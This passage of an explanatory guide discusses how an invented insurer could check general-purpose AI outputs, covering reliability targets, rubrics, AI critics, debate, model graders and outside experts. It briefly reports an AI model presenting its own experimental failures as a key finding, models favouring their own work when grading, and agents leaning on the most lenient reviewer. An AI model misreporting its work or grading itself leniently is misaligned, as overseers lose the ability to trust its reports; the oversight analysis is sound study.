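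A firm also has to decide who may loosen the checks. Under Dodge's plan, a run of good items is enough. HealthDay reports that two other companies with new pilots in Utah, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. Approval takes longer, but it lets someone ask whether the first 100 patients included enough difficult cases. The insurer could require both a clean run and written approval from someone outside the department that wants the tool.

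### Qualifying the model together with its reviewers

Customers receive the combined output of the model and the review process, so a firm ought to test the two together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The firm first sets a reliability target for the combined result. It then runs an AI agent on representative cases with known answers, uses half of them to find the cheapest rule for sending work to a person, and tests that rule unchanged on the other half. The combination qualifies only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence range for its reliability reaches the target.

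For a rule that sends finished work with low confidence to a reviewer, the reliability of the whole is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The target was 76 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach the target, a person had to review 39.2 percent of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6 percent with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. A firm that compared only their accuracy would not have seen that GPT-5.4 required about a third more review.

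A good average isn't enough to qualify. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2 percent with only 10.9 percent of cases reviewed, but it did not qualify because the lower end of its range was 72.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings had only five different values, and no rule based on them met the target without sending every case to a person.

The test's weak point is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90 percent of the cases sent to a person would end up right (h). The lowest h at which a system would still qualify was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. If h were 70 percent, only three of the 16 systems would qualify under the same rules. The insurer can't use its 70 percent catch rate as h, because h also counts cases where the model was already right and the reviewer left its answer alone. It would have to measure h by following reviewed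 cases to their final result.

A target of 76 percent is also far too low for decisions about claims. When the target rose to 85 percent, every system needed a person to review more than 90 percent of cases. Under the 90 percent assumption, no rule could have exceeded 90 percent reliability, because the reviewers would make too many mistakes.

### Starting again after a model update

These counts are valid only if the same system produced every output. Suppose the insurer has done 240 of its 300 high-tier checks when the developer releases a new version of the model, and the last 60 checks cover the new version. Even if all 300 are clean, only the last 60 provide much evidence about the model now in use, and they put its error rate below 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The insurer should therefore return to its strictest level of checking after every update, without waiting for an error.

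Under READY, a firm that changes its target or its assumption about the reviewers can recalculate from saved results, without new outputs. If it changes its definition of a correct answer, it can mark the saved work again, provided it kept the necessary evidence. After a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles, the firm has to run the agent and the test again.

The insurer can save some expert time by giving the new version the 300 cases that its experts have already checked. If the new version recommends the same payment in 260 of them, for the same reasons, the experts only need to look at the other 40, which takes eight hours instead of 60. This works better for payments than for letters, whose wording may change every time. The insurer still needs to check new claims, because it may have adjusted the model's instructions to suit the old ones.

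If an update reached every use at once, all of them would return to full checking in the same week, and the experts don't have time to check even the high-tier outputs in full. Where the developer lets customers keep an older version for a time, the insurer can move a few uses to the new one each week, starting with those where mistakes do the least harm.

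## Uses for which the firm has no expert

Sampling and targeted review only work if somebody can judge the outputs selected. Of the invented insurer's 400 high-tier outputs a week, 100 come from fields in which it employs no expert. They belong to three use cases:

- 60 summaries of doctors' reports for injury claims;
- 30 answers to managers' questions about dismissing staff;
- 10 one-page assessments of cracked buildings, which the model writes from surveyors' reports.

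At 12 minutes each, checking all 100 would take 20 hours a week: 12 hours from a doctor, six from an employment lawyer and two from a structural engineer. That is too little work for three new employees, so the insurer has to find the expertise elsewhere, do without it or change the uses.

### Expertise applied in advance

An expert can write down some of their judgment before the outputs arrive. The insurer could hire a doctor for a few weeks to write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking each summary. The criteria might include whether the summary gives every diagnosis, any earlier injury to the same part of the body and the expected date of recovery. The doctor would also write escalation rules, which set out when staff should consult a doctor however good the summary looks, for example after any head injury. Claims handlers would then mark each summary with the original report open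 beside it.

A rubric helps most with catching omissions. A handler may not know that a brief loss of consciousness matters after a car accident, but if the rubric lists it, they can check whether the report mentions it.

Suppose the doctor charges £150 an hour and spends eight hours reading 40 old summaries, 12 hours writing and ten hours planting errors in 50 test summaries. The insurer pays £4,500 once. If the doctor instead checked all 60 summaries each week, the insurer would pay £1,800 a week.

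In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) calls this role "Human-on-the-Bridge" and uses it to test AI agents before release. An expert sets the goals and scoring rules and can add traps for the agent. Software then runs long, difficult conversations with the agent, and several AI jurors score the transcript and identify the turns where the agent went wrong. In trials with agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and coding, strong agents failed only on particular measures or at particular moments. A small model could run the tests, but in subtle cases the firm would still need to compare its results with a larger model's. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the tool.

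The research group Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether AI could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The insurer should likewise avoid judging a summary by its average score, because a summary that meets 19 of 20 criteria is dangerous if it leaves out a fractured vertebra.

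A rubric also covers only the errors its writer thought of. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A non-expert whose rubric asked for a clear key finding might well have marked that item as met.

The test summaries can expose this weakness if the doctor plants some errors that the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose the handlers find 28 of the 30 errors that the rubric covers and 2 of the 20 that it doesn't. Their overall catch rate is 60 percent, but they would miss almost anything the doctor didn't foresee.

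Relins and Birks doubt that experts can properly evaluate general-purpose models, because the field has no agreed criteria, established methods or body of past findings. This is a serious objection when an expert declares a model safe in general, but a weaker one when a doctor evaluates summaries of injury reports, because the doctor knows what such a summary should contain. The doctor may not know how language models fail, though, so they should read the model's summaries before writing the rubric.

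### AI critics and debates

A second AI model can look for errors that the rubric missed. The insurer could ask it to compare each summary with the report and list anything wrong or missing, with page numbers. The handler can then confirm, for example, that page 14 mentions numbness in the left hand and that the summary doesn't. But whether the numbness matters is a medical question, so the second model's comments are more useful as flags for a doctor than as advice to the handler.

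A critic can find different errors depending on how the firm asks. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct set of chemistry results and five altered versions. ChatGPT spotted three of the five alterations when Lavinda asked only for an evaluation. It found the other two after Lavinda added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. In one of these cases, it recognised that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that the correction made false. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct version.

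Six conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but the experiment suggests a trade-off for the insurer. If the insurer told its critic that every summary contains a mistake, the critic would probably find more real errors but also raise more false alarms, and the handler lacks the medical knowledge to tell them apart.

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. This should help the judge if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants without expertise in the subject chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose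 from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the debate corrected some false beliefs but still left participants wrong about four times in ten.

Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. The group's accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be due to chance. An insurer should therefore not expect much from giving a handler one persuasive assistant.

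Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to votes from confident judges, accuracy after the debate was 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Individual judges were also more accurate when they were confident. They were right 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. If the insurer's handlers did equally well on its 100 outputs, they would settle 28 confidently, get seven of those wrong, and still need an expert for the other 72.

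Results from other experiments vary. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate has not consistently worked better than letting the judge answer directly. Neither kind of experiment quite matches the situation of the insurer's handlers, who can read the whole medical report but don't understand all of it.

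The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in skill between overseer and AI, but all four became less successful as the AI grew stronger. A handler who can judge debates about this year's summaries may do worse with next year's model.

### Model graders and the errors they share

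Some AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study did better without a debate than people did with one. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement 85 percent of the time before reading the debate and 79 percent afterwards. It may have already known about these topics from training. Still, the result suggests the insurer might do better to replace the handler with a model grader.

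OpenAI trained an experimental grader for GDPval, its test of professional work, to predict which of two pieces of work an expert would prefer. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute for experts. The insurer's grader would have a harder job, because it would have to judge whether a single summary leaves out a diagnosis. The doctors in the Hannover study also found it easier to agree on comparisons than on errors.

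AI graders seem to do worse on the substance of specialist work than on its general direction. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems work on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 resulting papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction every time, but with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. RAND, which compared five ways of using AI to grade by rubric, also warns that AI graders diverge from experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

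A grader can notice the right problems and still be too lenient. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that wrote research papers and used AI tools to review their drafts. The tools flagged many of the problems that human reviewers later found. But on one paper the agent's own review mostly returned "weak reject", while the human experts rejected it outright. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. An insurer that tries several graders and keeps the one that approves the most summaries would make the same mistake.

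The grader also needs the original documents. Without the full report, for example, it can't detect what a medical summary left out. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that in a study of 936 AI agents doing research, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text.

#### Favouring their own work

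GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers in the Carnegie Mellon study and found 11 of its 15 free of violations, more than for any other system. It may have written the best papers, but other research gives reason for doubt. In an early experiment, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4 and two weaker models scored summaries, and GPT-4 was much better than the others at recognising its own. A later study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

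Because of self-preference, a model may be a poor judge of whether an insurer should keep using it or return the work to staff. Using a grader from a different developer should at least avoid the model's preference for its own text.

#### Sharing the same mistakes

A different developer's model may still make the same mistakes. Lavinda cites an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who inserted one invented detail into each of a set of patient descriptions. With ordinary instructions, six models repeated or elaborated the invented detail in 50 to 83 percent of their outputs. If two models each accepted half of such details and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept a quarter of them, and more if their mistakes tended to coincide.

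More graders don't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent when the panel mixed different models. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. The researchers had instructed the judges to start with true or false beliefs, so these figures measure how well a panel corrects itself, not how often its members would make mistakes in actual grading.

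A grader that shares the model's misconceptions can be much less useful than its test results suggest. Suppose three of the 60 weekly summaries contain a serious error. A grader that catches 80 percent of errors misses 0.6 a week. If half the errors come from shared misconceptions, and the grader catches none of those but still catches 80 percent of the rest, it misses 1.8 a week. Tests with seeded errors may not reveal this problem, because a doctor invented those errors and the grader may not be prone to them. The insurer should also test the grader on errors that a doctor has found in the model's real summaries.

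### Hiring or sharing outside experts

Rubrics, critics and graders all leave some questions for an expert, whom the insurer can pay by the hour. The fees below are assumptions:

| Use case | Hours a week to check everything | Fee per hour | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries | 12 | £150 | £1,800 |
| Answers about dismissals | 6 | £250 | £1,500 |
| Building assessments | 2 | £120 | £240 |

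The total is £3,540 a week, or about £184,000 a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the model saves. If a medical summary saves a handler half an hour at £30 an hour, the insurer saves £15 but spends £30 on the doctor's check. Having the handler read the report would be cheaper. The doctor might still be worth the money, since no doctor looked at these claims before, but that benefit would come from the doctor rather than the model.

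Several insurers could share a doctor, or a body that tests claims tools for all of them. Relins and Birks want something similar for police forces. They argue that experts who can evaluate general-purpose AI are too scarce for every force to have its own, so a national body should pool their skills. They also want the body to be independent of vendors and police, to be able to refuse or suspend a use, and to publish its methods and findings so others can check them.

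A shared body for insurers could maintain rubrics and test cases that no single firm could afford. But it would know less about each firm's files, and a tool that works on one insurer's medical reports may do worse on another's. If insurers paid for the body, it might also be slow to fail tools they wanted to use. Competition lawyers would have to make sure that a shared rubric for summaries didn't become an agreement about which injuries to compensate.

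Confidentiality is a larger problem for weekly review than for writing a rubric. Writing the rubric might require 40 old reports with the names removed, while full review would send 60 claimants' medical reports a week to someone outside the company. The insurer needs a lawful basis for sharing them, a contract that limits their use and a secure system for reading them. Removing names may not be enough, because the date and details of an unusual accident can identify the person.

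The insurer is still responsible to its customers after it hires an expert. The contract should state what the expert will compare, how long each check should take and whether the expert can stop an output. A doctor who receives only the summaries can't find omissions, and one who is paid £5 per signature has little reason to look for them.

### Relying on the developer's tests

Developers also pay experts to test their models, often with impressive results. Patwardhan and colleagues report in a later update to GDPval that experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's about 74 percent of the time. Before an insurer without its own experts relies on this result, it has to find out whether anyone tested the work it wants the model to do.

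GDPval's 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, pharmacists and mechanical engineers, but not doctors, structural engineers, underwriters, actuaries or claims adjusters. The tasks leave out work that involves personal data, special software or extensive tacit knowledge, so none closely resembles reading a claimant's medical history. GDPval also gives the model the full context at the start, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance declined when they provided less. A manager who asks about dismissing someone for lateness may not mention that the employee is pregnant or recently reported a safety problem, although either fact could change the answer.

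Newer tests cover some of the gaps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's successor to GDPval uses longer projects from consulting, finance and design. A legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, is closer to what the insurer needs, because a piece of work with one material factual error scores zero on its main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. The insurer would also need the pass rate itself, because a model could pass only 20 percent of tasks and still more than double another model's 9 percent. Each task also comes with a detailed brief, and the insurer's managers don't write briefs like that.

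Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later round of tests met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A developer's test is therefore more useful for ruling a model out than for approving it. If the developer reports that a model often misreads scanned documents, the insurer doesn't need to pay a doctor to find that out.

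### Narrowing the use, buying a narrow tool or declining

The insurer can also change the task so that its staff can check more of it. Instead of summarizing a medical report, the model could list every diagnosis, treatment and earlier injury in it, with page numbers. The handler could then read those pages and confirm each entry, but not that the list was complete. This saves less time than a summary but leaves less for the model to get wrong.

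Relins and Birks recommend using a narrow tool, built and tested for one task, wherever one is available. A general-purpose model in specialised packaging doesn't count. A narrow tool might detect a particular fracture in X-ray images, and come with a measured error rate and research on how it fails. They accept that a firm will often find no such tool, because the data don't exist or the cost is too high. In that case, they want the firm to record why it needs a general-purpose model, so that it doesn't choose one merely for convenience.

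#### The case for a pause

Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose models operationally until there is enough evidence about how the models behave in each kind of task. All AI makes mistakes. The error rate and typical failures of a narrow tool are known, but a force often doesn't know how a general-purpose model fails, or even how to find out. A false detail in a summary could leave a child unprotected or lead the authorities to intervene in a family without cause. Such a failure would also damage public trust in other forces that had done nothing wrong.

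Relins and Birks' strongest argument is that once officers depend on a tool and leaders have promised savings, a force will find it hard to withdraw the tool, whatever researchers later discover. Each new use takes only a prompt, so evaluation that starts after deployment will never keep up with new uses. A pause requires evidence before anyone uses the model, which gives organisations that want the benefits a reason to pay for the research. The pause would end once researchers had methods for evaluating particular tasks and findings good enough to describe how models perform in them, which Relins and Birks consider achievable.

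#### What the alternative costs

A pause doesn't remove errors, because the people who go back to doing the work make errors too. The Hannover specialist found some in the advice centre's own answers. Without the model, the insurer's claims handlers would read long medical reports with no more medical knowledge than they have now, and would sometimes overlook a diagnosis. Relins and Birks mostly compare general-purpose models with narrow ones, but for many of the insurer's tasks the realistic alternative is a handler working without a model, who may be tired.

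Delay also has drawbacks. If each summary saves half an hour, 60 summaries a week save 30 hours. Without them, the insurer has to hire another handler or let injured people wait longer for their money. Relins and Birks acknowledge benefits for police too, since officers spend much of their time on paperwork.

Even with the same average error rate, however, the handlers and the model could pose different risks, because different handlers tend to make different mistakes, while a model can make the same one in every file. The insurer also doesn't know either error rate. It could ask a doctor to check 50 of the handlers' notes and 50 of the model's summaries without telling the doctor which were which. If 20 percent of the notes and 10 percent of the summaries had a serious error, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 14 points, so a comparison of this size would reveal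 only a large difference.

The demand for evidence before deployment is also hard to reconcile with Relins and Birks' view that each deployment has to generate its own evidence in operation. The insurer can partly get round this by having the model summarise medical reports from closed claims and paying a doctor to check the results before any summary influences a live claim. The insurer can then still drop the tool before its staff depend on it, which is the best part of the argument for a pause. The evidence will be incomplete, because old claims can't show how handlers will behave once they have summaries to rely on.

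### A procedure for the three uses

The insurer can take each use through the same steps:

1. Find out how staff do the work without the model, how long it takes and how often they get it wrong.
2. Narrow the task so that staff can check as much as possible, or buy a narrow tool if a suitable one exists.
3. Hire an expert to check outputs from closed cases and to write the rubric and escalation rules.
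4. Have an expert approve live outputs if the law, the developer's terms or the possible harm requires it. Otherwise, let staff or a grader check them only after measuring their catch rate.
5. Decline the use if the errors are too frequent or the checks cost more than the model is worth.

**Medical summaries.** The insurer replaces each summary with a list of findings and page numbers. A doctor checks the lists for 300 closed claims, which takes 60 hours and costs £9,000, and marks a sample of the handlers' old notes for comparison. If the doctor finds no serious errors and would catch 70 percent of any that exist, the rule of three puts the error rate below 1.4 percent, or less than one list a week. The insurer can then use the tool on live claims. The doctor reads 15 reports a week for £450, starting with claims that the insurer intends to refuse or reduce on medical grounds, then those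 that the rubric or an AI critic flags. The doctor also always reads a few at random. To cover the £450, each of the 60 weekly lists would have to save a handler 15 minutes, half the time that a summary saves. If the doctor finds that the lists miss more than the handlers' notes did, the insurer drops the tool.

**Answers about dismissals.** Suppose an employment lawyer needs 15 minutes to answer a manager's question and 12 minutes to check the model's answer. If the lawyer rejects one answer in five and starts again, the average is 12 minutes plus a fifth of 15, or 15 minutes, so the model saves no time. If the insurer uses Claude, Anthropic's policy would also require a qualified person to review legal advice before a manager relied on it. The insurer should decline this use and give managers the lawyer's phone number. The model can still put the events in date order before the call, because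 the manager can check the dates against the personnel file.

**Assessments of cracked buildings.** The surveyor who inspected the house already knows about the willow and the clay. The insurer can send the model's page back to the surveyor for approval before anyone acts on it, which needs no new expert and shares no new data. Checking ten assessments a week should take about two hours. Surveyors may not notice mistakes in their own reports, so a structural engineer should read the full report whenever the assessment recommends closing a claim for ground movement. If a surveyor won't approve the page, the claims handler should ask the surveyor for a written conclusion and use that instead.
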